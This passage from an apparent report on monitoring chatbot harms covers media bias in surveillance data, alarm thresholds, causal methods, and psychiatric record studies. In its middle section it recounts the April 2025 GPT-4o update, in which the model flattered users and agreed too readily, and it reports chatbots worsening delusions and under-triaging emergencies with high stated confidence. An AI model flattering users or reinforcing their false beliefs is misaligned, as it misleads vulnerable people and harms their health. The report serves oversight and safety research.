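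A news story about chatbots and delusions could affect several sources of data within days. Users might ask the chatbot about delusions, relatives might call helplines, journalists would look for similar cases, and psychiatrists might start asking patients about AI. Bergson and colleagues found 28 cases, of which clinicians recorded 24 after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model may have been the cause, but chatbot use and press interest were also growing. Bergson and colleagues sensibly recommend that clinicians routinely ask about AI use, but this will raise the number of recorded cases even if nothing else changes. Hospitals should therefore also record how many patients they ask.

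Incident databases can generate their own publicity. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian attributed a similar claim to a "study" in a headline. Readers of such an article may submit more incidents.

Some data sources are less sensitive to news coverage than others. When COVID-19 first reached the UK, media coverage pushed up syndromic indicators. *The COVID-19 pandemic*, a paper on the challenges for syndromic surveillance, reports that telephone services had historically been among the sources most susceptible to this effect, so analysts gave priority to sources that the media had affected less. For AI harms, news coverage should affect hospital admissions less than helpline calls, and helpline calls less than incident reports.

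A rise in reports of harm is more credible if it starts before media coverage than if it starts the day after, because coverage can increase without an increase in harm. *Pandemic Public Health Paradox* found that coverage of the 2009 flu pandemic in five European countries followed newsworthy events rather than the number of cases, and surged before the disease had spread there.

A rise that coincides with a news story can still reflect real harm. Kostkova, Fowler and colleagues (2013), in *Major Infection Events Over 5 Years*, found that public searches about infections followed media coverage less closely than they had expected. In autumn 2009, searches for flu rose along with cases, although coverage did not. Using search volume to adjust statistically for publicity can also hide part of a real rise, because the harm itself may prompt people to search.

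### Ranking alarms for people to review

All of these methods still divide counts into alarms and non-alarms. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that collects public health data, abandoned this approach. Threshold rules had produced tens of thousands of alarms, and the staff could not tell whether an uneventful day meant that nothing was wrong or that the thresholds were badly set. They went back to browsing the data by hand, guided partly by the news.

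The replacement system in *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking*, by Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, scores each data point by how far it departs from expectations and shows reviewers the highest scores first. It handles up to five million data points a day. In a three-month evaluation, three reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as before and logged up to 49 in a session, compared with one or two previously.

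The figure of 54 comes from a comparison with manual browsing, not threshold alarms. Reviewers were also five times faster with the system than with an early version that had the ranking but only a basic display, which means much of the gain came from the interface. Many of the events they recorded were data errors, not outbreaks. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that events the reviewers never saw were far more common than events they misjudged, but don't estimate how many went unseen.

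Ranking makes good use of limited staff, but reviewers don't see real problems that are ranked too low. An AI company using ranking could also have reviewers read a few randomly chosen lower-ranked items each day to estimate how many real problems they are missing.

Automating the review itself looks riskier. Lake and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 67,505 past alarms in England and epidemiologists' decisions about them. It identified only 51.5% of the alarms that had needed action.

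### Setting the limit by cost

The right limit depends on how much worse it is to miss a harm than to investigate a false alarm. Suppose a weekly count jumps by four standard deviations once every five years, analysts have one week to detect the jump, and missing it causes $1 million in harm. The table shows the average yearly cost of each limit if a false alarm costs $20,000 in staff time, and if it costs $200,000.

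| Limit, in standard deviations | False alarms a year | Jumps missed | Yearly cost at $20,000 per false alarm | Yearly cost at $200,000 per false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.18 | 2% | $28,000 | $241,000 |
| 2.5 | 0.32 | 7% | **$20,000** | $78,000 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 16% | $33,000 | **$46,000** |
| 4 | 0.002 | 50% | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Cheaper investigations therefore justify a lower limit. The customary limit of three standard deviations is best only in the last column. Any fixed limit implicitly puts a price on harm, although doing so is contestable.

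The same reasoning applies to what happens after an alarm. A response is worthwhile if the probability that the harm is real exceeds

cost of responding wrongly / (cost of responding wrongly + cost of failing to respond)

If an investigation costs $20,000 and catching a real harm saves $1 million, investigating is worthwhile once the probability of harm reaches 2%. If withdrawing a feature by mistake would cost $2 million, the company should be at least 67% sure the harm is real before doing so.

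### Alarm fatigue and the cost of waiting

One reason for caution is that staff who see too many useless alarms stop using the system, as the Delphi reviewers showed. Another is that the public may act on a false alarm. Kostkova and colleagues recall that some parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine after heavy coverage of a single, later discredited paper linking it to autism.

A moral panic about chatbots could likewise frighten people away from a source of help. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) notes that people with psychosis have long built delusions around books, films and new technology. A delusion involving a chatbot is therefore not necessarily a new kind of harm, although an old kind can still become more common.

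Waiting can also do harm. The painkiller Vioxx stayed on sale until 2004, although some researchers argue that its risk to the heart was visible up to four years earlier. More than 500,000 American infants received the rotavirus vaccine Rotashield before its withdrawal in 1999. In the two weeks or so after vaccination, it raised the risk of a dangerous bowel obstruction more than 20-fold. Davis reports that when the Vaccine Safety Datalink later ran the new monitoring on its old records week by week, it detected the problem fairly easily.

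Good surveillance can also ease alarm. In 2005, a few people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after receiving a new meningitis vaccine. Weekly monitoring showed no increase in the disorder, which helped vaccination continue while researchers planned a larger study.

The best compromise is probably a low threshold for starting an investigation and a much higher one for warning the public. The Vaccine Safety Datalink worked this way when it reported only one of its first ten alarms to outsiders. But an AI company has more reason than a health agency to dismiss an alarm about its own product, so an independent assessor should see every alarm, including those the company decides are false.

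## Checking an alarm and acting on it

If the threshold for investigating is low, most investigations will end in a harmless explanation, so the quickest checks should come first. A sensible order is:

1. Look for data faults and changed definitions, such as duplicate records or a new classifier.
2. Check whether use of the product has grown, and whether the rise began before or after any news coverage.
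3. Read a sample of cases from before and after the rise, shuffled so that readers don't know which are which.
4. Look for the same change in another source.
5. Test for cause.
6. Decide what to do, and record the reasons.

Suppose a company's weekly count of conversations in which users show serious distress rises from 180,000 to 240,000 in a month. The table shows how the first three steps might shrink the rise.

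| Check | Finding | Remaining rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 240,000 instead of 180,000 | 33% |
| Data faults | The system counted 6,000 conversations twice | 30% |
| Exposure | Users had 10% more conversations of all kinds | 18% |
| Sample of cases | 58% of flagged conversations are real cases, down from 60% | 14% |

If staff read 1,000 flagged conversations from each period, the true rise could be anywhere from about 6% to 23% because of sampling error alone. If they read only 200 from each, they could not be sure there was a rise. Reading the conversations also shows what kind of case is new. If most of the extra conversations come from a voice feature launched that month, staff know where to look for a cause.

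A second source is better at confirming a rise than at ruling one out, because a rise confined to one chatbot may be too small to show up in a country's emergency visits.

Some responses can begin before all six steps are complete. A company can pause the release of an update while staff are still looking for duplicates, and resume it the next day.

### Testing for cause

A real rise in distress among a chatbot's users doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González) describes three possible links that psychiatrists at UC San Francisco are considering. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of psychosis, it may cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or it may worsen the illness in people already prone to it. Restricting use would do little good in the first case. The psychiatrists plan to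 compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which might show whether heavy use or the illness came first.

For whole populations, researchers can use natural experiments, which are events that change some people's exposure for reasons unrelated to the harm. The usual calculation is called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in the exposed group − change in the comparison group

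Suppose a company releases an update in Canada a month before Australia. These are invented rates of distressed conversations per 100,000.

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada (updated) | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| Australia (not yet updated) | 48 | 54 | +6 |

The estimated effect is 15 − 6 = 9 per 100,000. Looking only at Canada would give 15, and comparing the two countries only after the release would give 11. The estimate of 9 assumes that both rates would have risen by the same amount without the update. The company doesn't need this assumption if it chooses at random which users get the update first.

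Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, applied this method to a staged release. In 2023 the petition site Change.org introduced a tool that drafts petitions, launching it in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. Access to the tool made the median petition 54 words longer, or 49%, and raised the average similarity between petitions by 23%. The share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3, so there may have been no change.

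Independent raters judged petitions to be better written and more persuasive, on average, when their writers had access to the tool. The growing sameness was visible only across thousands of petitions, so nobody reading a single one would have seen a problem. Only a little over half of the petitions in that period used the tool, so the effect on those that did was probably larger than these figures suggest.

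Service outages can reveal reliance on AI within hours. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled 5,868 outages of AI services and compared them with records of automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level, while existing programs kept running. The same operators released other kinds of software at the usual rate, so a general slowdown probably doesn't explain the drop. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) similarly uses ChatGPT outages to estimate how using the chatbot affects students' grades. But an outage of a few hours is too short to reveal harms that take months to develop or fade.

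National bans last longer, but people get round them. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal (88,022 people in all) and estimated that losing access cut output by 6.4%. The researchers note that an earlier analysis, covering only four days on either side of the ban's start, found no significant overall effect. According to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Italian searches about VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, jumped on the first working day of the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) concludes that output recovered quickly because users got round the ban. Bonabi and colleagues think such workarounds barely affected their result, but if many developers kept using ChatGPT, the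 true effect of losing it is larger than 6.4%.

Sudden model changes are common but harder to interpret, because they often reach every user at once and leave no comparison group. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied 137,154 posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The shares of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and feeling attached to it began to rise when GPT-4o came out in May 2024. However, the method allowed trends to change only on the dates of twelve major releases, so if a change had begun a few weeks earlier or later, the method would still have placed it on one of those dates. The paper makes no formal claim about cause and notes that ChatGPT's memory feature arrived in April 2024.

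### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The episode is a good retrospective test of early warning because a lot has come out about what the company knew.

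OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change was training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence. Its automated pre-launch tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, people liked the new version. They were also more likely to come back daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Finally, some of the staff who tried the model by hand said it felt off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

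The accounts differ on how clear that last warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a channel to discuss it.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March | Users send OpenAI's leaders puzzling emails about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT |
| Late March | OpenAI releases the previous update |
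| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the new update to all users, who soon complain about flattery |
| 27 April | OpenAI decides that the model is misbehaving and changes its standing instructions that night |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the March version, which takes about 24 hours |

The faulty version was therefore in use for at most about five days. Users, testers and outsiders noticed the problem. One outsider, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, told Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback that the model's behaviour went against the company's own goals for it. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, sometimes let volunteers try updates first, and announce even subtle updates.

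But the March version was sycophantic too, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time. The rollback reversed the sudden increase in sycophancy but not the gradual increase before it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that the problem continued after the rollback, but not how many crises ChatGPT caused or which version was responsible.

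### What could have given earlier warning

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so we have to infer any answer. The dates in the table are estimates, except those for the testers' warning and the Reddit posts. The Reddit date comes from a reconstruction by Dai and colleagues.

| Indicator | Earliest warning | Weakness |
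| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed test conversations, scored for sycophancy | Before the March release | Needs an older version for comparison |
| Testers' judgement | Before 24 April | OpenAI received this warning and overruled it |
| Share of live replies that flatter the user | 25 or 26 April | Little faster than users' complaints |
| Thumbs-up ratings and daily returns | Never | Both improved as the model got worse |
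| Reddit posts about therapy | 29 October 2024 | Measures a kind of use, not harm |

The fixed test is the most promising of these, and it was feasible because Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. But if OpenAI had compared each version only with the previous one, the April version would have looked less extreme beside the March one, just as a moving baseline hides a slow rise. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler agrees that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy, but asks what the tests would have shown.

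The A/B test could have measured harm as well as popularity. If 0.15% of users normally show some sign of harm, an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase requires about 290,000 users in each group, less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's users at the time. The sign would have to be chosen carefully, because a user may seem delighted when the chatbot has just praised their delusion.

Dai and colleagues got the Reddit date by running a monitoring method on old posts as if they were arriving day by day. The method raises an alarm when a topic's share of posts has risen more than 5% above its earlier average, and it limits the chance of any false alarm to 10% however long it runs. The alarm about therapy would have come in October 2024, six months before the sycophantic update.

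That lead is less impressive than it sounds, partly because Dai and colleagues chose to track therapy knowing what happened later. When they used categories learned from posts up to March 2023, the method never raised an alarm. A category for gratitude towards ChatGPT would have raised one at about the same time as therapy, and nobody would have thought it urgent. OpenAI had also already published a discussion of emotional reliance in August 2024, and Dai and colleagues cite a Washington Post article on AI therapy dated 25 October, four days before the alarm. The alarm would have added a measured trend to these concerns, which might have justified writing a sycophancy test or starting to count distressed conversations.

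OpenAI has since acted on a routine count. In June 2025 it rolled back an update to another model, o4-mini, because more of its content was being flagged. Dai and colleagues know of no earlier rollback for that reason.

### Six phases and who assigns them

Abraham and colleagues propose matching the response to the phase a harm has reached. The table pairs their six phases with some of the responses they suggest.

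| Phase | Meaning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No evidenced occurrence | No known cases, perhaps because nobody has looked | Scan for first signs |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered cases at a low rate, without sustained growth | Early-warning monitoring |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Cases grow faster than use | Investigate immediately and require human review |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate stays high relative to use | Investigate, audit and supervise more tightly |
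| Endemic and mitigated | Cases continue, but at a lower rate and with less severity | Keep enforcing the controls |
| Rare and mitigated | Cases are infrequent and mild | Maintain the controls and watch for a return |

A harm can also move backwards, for example if a safeguard stops working.

Abraham and colleagues want a panel of experts to assign the phase, mainly because their own algorithm did little better than chance on news-based data about self-driving cars. Their published rules also overlap. A harm at a low but rising level fits both "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion", although the rules prescribe monitoring for the first and immediate investigation for the second. For deepfakes, the rules gave "endemic and mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" instead because they knew of no outside intervention that had reduced the risk in all areas. Their judgement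 was reasonable, but they could not have reached it from the data.

Their evidence that a panel would do better is weak. They tried only their own reading of the self-driving reports, and they analysed the official collision records in the same paper, so the records may have influenced that reading. Even so, the dates they chose, June 2022 for Cruise's arrival and October 2023 for its exit, were six months and two months later than the nearest shifts in those records. They also concede that their reasoning identified changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

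They assumed that no company would make its cars more dangerous, so any rise in incidents had to come from more driving. The same assumption would have misled a panel on chatbots in April 2025, when OpenAI made its product worse while believing it had improved it.

A fair test would give several independent panels the same news reports about a harm for which good records exist, without showing them the records. Researchers could then check whether the panels agreed with one another and with the records. The unease of OpenAI's testers is some evidence in favour of human judgement, but nobody has published how often they felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine.

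### Who can act, and whether they will

| | Cheap, reversible first step | Stronger power | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | Pause a release, change the chatbot's instructions or restore an earlier version | Withdraw a model or feature | May lose users or revenue by acting |
| Regulator | Ask for data and an explanation | Order changes, impose fines or block a service | Has only the powers that the law gives it |
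| Health agency | Ask clinicians to record patients' chatbot use | Warn the public | Usually has no authority over software |
| Court | Order a company to preserve or disclose records | Award damages or order changes | Acts only when somebody sues, usually after the harm |

The company that runs the AI is nearly always the fastest to act on an alarm. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions within hours of deciding that something was wrong. But even reversible steps can upset some users, who have grown attached to the version they lose.

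Regulators can act abruptly, as Italy's data protection authority did when it blocked ChatGPT. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Courts are slower, but a lawsuit can have effects before any ruling. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

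For some harms, detection changes little unless somebody has both the power and the duty to respond. Abraham and colleagues contrast Uber, which suspended all its self-driving operations after a fatal crash in 2018, with deepfake tools, which programmers had copied thousands of times before any regulator took an interest. Nobody can recall software that anonymous users run on their own computers, but an alarm about it can still prompt public warnings or action by the platforms where its output appears.

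A chatbot that runs on a company's own servers is more like Uber's cars, because the company can change it for everyone within a day, but the company has no duty to do so when an alarm is raised. OpenAI overruled its testers in April 2025, and commercial pressure continued after it had made ChatGPT safer. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that in October Altman said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health and could now relax most of the restrictions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month OpenAI set a goal, in an internal memo, of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Relaxing the restrictions may have been justified, but outsiders had no series of figures to check whether it was.

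Companies could create such a duty for themselves, or regulators could impose one, by deciding in advance how to respond to an alarm. For example, an update's rollout could pause automatically if signs of harm among its first users passed a set limit, and resume only after a named person outside the product team explained in writing why it was safe. If a needless pause costs $50,000 and catching a real fault saves $1 million, the rule from the previous section justifies pausing once the probability of a real fault reaches about 5%.

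## Tracking changes in how people seek help

Chatbots could harm people by changing where they go for help. Someone in distress may confide in a chatbot and tell nobody else, which is the harm the draft definition of help-seeking covers. Someone with an urgent illness may reach a doctor too late because a chatbot reassured them. Both harms are hard to distinguish from harmless changes, because many people who ask a chatbot about a symptom never needed a doctor.

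### Who asks chatbots about health

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports the newest large US survey, which Pew Research Center ran in June 2026. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked separately about physical and mental health. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) describes a Gallup survey that also asked about skipped visits. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people aged 12 to 21. The table paraphrases the survey questions.

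| Survey | Respondents | Question | Yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | Do you ever use chatbots for any of eight health reasons? | 34% |
| | | Do you use them to help decide whether to see a doctor? | 15% |
| KFF | 1,343 adults, February–March 2026 | Have you used AI for advice about your physical health in the past year? | 29% |
| | | And about your mental health? | 16% |
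| Raynes and Maese | Over 5,500 adults, October–December 2025 | Have you ever used AI for health information or advice? | 25% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 people aged 12–21, November 2025 | Have you ever asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed? | 19% |

Use is growing quickly. In a second poll, in May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The 19% that McBain and colleagues found was up from 13% a year earlier, although they had changed the wording slightly.

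These trends are more reliable than the levels of use, which depend heavily on the question asked and the people sampled. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* lists studies of adults in which 24% to 47% had used chatbots for mental health, far above KFF's figure of 16% for the past year.

People still seldom turn to chatbots first for help. According to YouGov, 8% of Americans go first to an AI tool for health guidance, compared with 24% who start with a search engine, 22% with a professional and 12% with friends or family. AI already ranks ahead of online forums. Many search engines also show AI-written summaries, so some people get AI advice without choosing it.

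Among the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63% had told nobody that they did so, though they may have told someone about their distress. The published percentages imply that about 30% of these users had discussed their mental health with a doctor in the past six months, compared with about 19% of the other respondents. Chatbots therefore don't seem to be simply replacing doctors for this age group, though people with worse problems may be more likely to use both. To apply the draft definition, researchers would have to ask respondents whom they had told about their distress.

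### Why fewer visits could be good or bad

Gallup asked recent users whether AI advice had stopped them from seeing a provider they "otherwise would have seen" in the past 30 days. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* gives a sample of 2,407 for this question, and 14% said yes. (Gallup converts this into 14 million adults, which implies 100 million recent users. That is more than the quarter of adults who, it says, have ever used AI for health, so the percentage is safer.)

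Some of those skipped visits were probably unnecessary. In the same survey, 22% said AI had helped them identify a problem earlier and 19% said it had helped them avoid needless tests or procedures. But these are users' own judgements, and someone who skipped a visit can't know what the doctor would have found.

Other users would have had no health advice without a chatbot, so using one did not replace a visit to a provider. In KFF's first poll, 19% of those who had used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. PBS reports that about four in ten of Gallup's respondents wanted help outside business hours.

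The number of visits doesn't show whether people solved their problems or delayed care. Suppose 1,000 people a month go to an emergency department with asthma and 100 of them need a hospital bed. Chatbots then persuade 100 of the milder patients to stay at home.

| | Visits | Admissions | Share admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| All 100 recover at home | 900 | 100 | 11% |
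| 80 recover, and 20 come in later and need a bed | 920 | 120 | 13% |

Visits fall in both situations, and the share of patients admitted rises because the total no longer includes mild cases. Only the number of admissions shows the delay, so a monitor should count severely ill patients per head of population. This count also needs a baseline that allows for pollen, colds and other ordinary causes of asthma.

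Calls to a crisis line are harder to interpret because they have no equivalent of a hospital admission. Product changes can also affect the number of calls. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that connects ChatGPT users at risk of suicide with someone they trust, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). If the feature works, calls might fall because trusted contacts step in, or rise because those contacts call for advice.

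Crisis-line, primary-care and emergency figures do not yet show whether chatbots have changed demand. Records of the advice that people receive are not a good substitute, because people often ignore it. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* includes a study in which 53% of patients whom an AI tool classed as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours.

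A more useful record would link the advice to what the person did next. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 sessions from 2025 on a symptom-checking website that recorded both the level of care it recommended and what users said they intended to do. A chatbot company could also ask users what they intend to do, but it would still have to check a sample of the answers against actual visits.

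### The test of ChatGPT Health

A test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to answer consumers' health questions, gives a specific reason to watch for delays in seeking care. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases and submitted each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department, an error doctors call under-triage.

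The 52% comes from only four cases, which were an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would lower the rate to 17%, so the figure depends mostly on which emergencies the researchers include. The errors should worry a health agency because they concerned illnesses that can become dangerous within hours while the patient still feels able to wait.

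ChatGPT Health also displayed its crisis-line banner inconsistently. The banner appeared for only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. For a patient who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the case included only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the case also included normal test results. An update that fixed this could increase calls to the crisis line even if distress had not increased.

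OpenAI objected to the method. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". In a fuller reply reported by Medical Economics, the company said that ChatGPT Health was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. It also said that only a limited number of people had access and that it was still improving the model before a wider release.

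*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly supports OpenAI. In it, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues ran the same four emergency cases on six other models and changed only the format.

| Format | Under-triage |
| --- | --- |
| Original wording, with a choice of four letters | 17% |
| Patient's own style, with a choice of four letters | 21% |
| Patient's own style, with a free answer | 50% |

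The format clearly matters, but free answers, which are closer to ordinary use, scored worse. Every free answer counted as an error recommended same-day care, which is less alarming than recommending a two-day wait. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health or let any model ask follow-up questions and receive replies, so OpenAI's main objection remains untested.

Other tests have found much lower rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of breathing problems, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* found that a purpose-built assistant under-triaged 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%).

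Users may get no hint that a chatbot's advice is wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 cases in which a chatbot underestimated an emergency, and in each case the chatbot rated its confidence as high.

OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health (OPB, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026), so even a low error rate could affect many people.

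### Two studies of psychiatric records

Two groups of psychiatric researchers have looked for harm in patients' records. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2025), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, searched 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients in the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. They found 181 matching notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes separately and then resolved their disagreements.

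They judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 patients. The potential harm involved delusions in 11 cases, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and eating disorders in five. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their illness or relieve loneliness, and 20 had used them for practical tasks. A search for harm alone would have missed these uses, which show that mentions of chatbots can rise without a rise in harm.

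At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, Bergson and colleagues found the 28 cases of chatbot-worsened psychosis described earlier. In 17 of them (61%), the patient was having a first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the patients who had used AI for ordinary purposes. But 25 of the 28 had already taken psychiatric medication. The researchers concluded that a chatbot had set off new symptoms in a healthy person in only three cases, and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

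| | Denmark | Vanderbilt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | September 2022 – June 2025 | December 2022 – April 2026 |
| Patients | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Who could count as a case | Any psychiatric patient | Patients with a psychotic disorder |
| Cases of harm | 38 (0.070%) | 28 (0.013%) |
| Delusions or psychosis only | 11 (0.020%) | 28 (0.013%) |

The Danish study's overall rate is five times Vanderbilt's, mainly because the Danish study included more kinds of harm. For delusions or psychosis alone, the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

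The Danish rate also equals OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07% for signs of psychosis or mania. This is a coincidence, because the Danish rate, like Vanderbilt's, covers a different population and period.

Clinical records give a different picture from the news. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with complete information on severity, 35 concerned a death by suicide, whereas the most common harm in the Danish records was worsening delusions. Only one of the 61 articles drew on police or medical documents.

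### How well the records would work as surveillance

Neither study could show whether harm was increasing. Mentions of chatbots in the Danish notes rose over time, but staff did not routinely ask patients about them. Østergaard says in Aarhus University's *New research* that part of the rise is probably due to greater awareness among staff. He also believes the recorded cases are only "the tip of the iceberg". If he is right on both points, the count could keep rising for years as staff discover more of the harm that already exists.

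The Danish search terms were too narrow to match a note that a patient spent all night talking to Gemini, or to "an AI". As other products gained users, the search would have missed a growing share of cases. Vanderbilt's restriction to psychotic disorders excludes other cases, such as a patient whose chatbot encouraged an eating disorder.

The timing of Vanderbilt's cases is weak evidence against GPT-4o. Of the 28 cases, 24 (86%) came after its release in May 2024. That period makes up about 57% of the study, so a constant rate would have produced about 16. Cases were about 4.5 times as frequent after the release as before it, but only four came before, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 13. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that weekly chatbot use in the United States grew sevenfold between January 2024 and December 2025, which could explain the whole increase.

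The high share of first episodes may also be misleading. Clinicians usually take a fuller history when they first meet a patient, so they may be more likely to learn about chatbot use then. The high share is still a good reason to include early-psychosis clinics in any monitoring system.

Both studies appeared five or six months after their data ended, which is reasonable for research but slow for early warning. Most of the delay is avoidable because a computer can repeat a text search every night.

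### A better monitor

The most important improvement would be to ask every patient the same question at intake. A psychiatric clinic could ask, "In the past 30 days, have you talked to an AI chatbot about your feelings or symptoms?" An emergency department could ask whether the patient consulted a chatbot about today's problem, what it advised, and when the symptoms began. Staff should record "not asked" separately from "no".

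Suppose 1,000 patients visit a clinic each month and 50 have used a chatbot in a harmful way. If staff ask 10% of patients in January and 60% in June, the recorded cases rise from about five to 30, although harmful use has not changed. Dividing by the number of patients asked gives 5% in both months. This correction works only if staff ask typical patients. At first they are likely to ask the ones they already suspect of heavy use, so the clinic should start its baseline only once staff are asking nearly everyone.

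Some patients will deny using a chatbot when asked, or mention it only weeks later, so a fixed text query of patients' notes would find cases that the question misses. The query should include general phrases and the names of all the main products. When a new product becomes popular, analysts should run the old and new lists side by side for several months. Clinicians should then read a sample of the matching notes without seeing the dates.

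Finally, the monitor needs a comparison group of patients who never use chatbots. These patients cannot have chatbot-worsened psychosis, so analysts need to compare the groups on an outcome that either could have, such as readmission within 90 days or a long delay between first symptoms and first treatment. Analysts could match each chatbot user with a non-user of the same age, sex, diagnosis and treatment history who came to the same clinic in the same month.

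Matching on earlier illness is essential. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25. Those at elevated risk of psychosis were no more likely to have tried AI, but 22% of users at elevated risk used it several times a day, compared with 10% of low-risk users. An unmatched study would therefore find more psychosis among heavy users even if chatbots had no effect. Matching can't remove differences that the records omit, such as loneliness.

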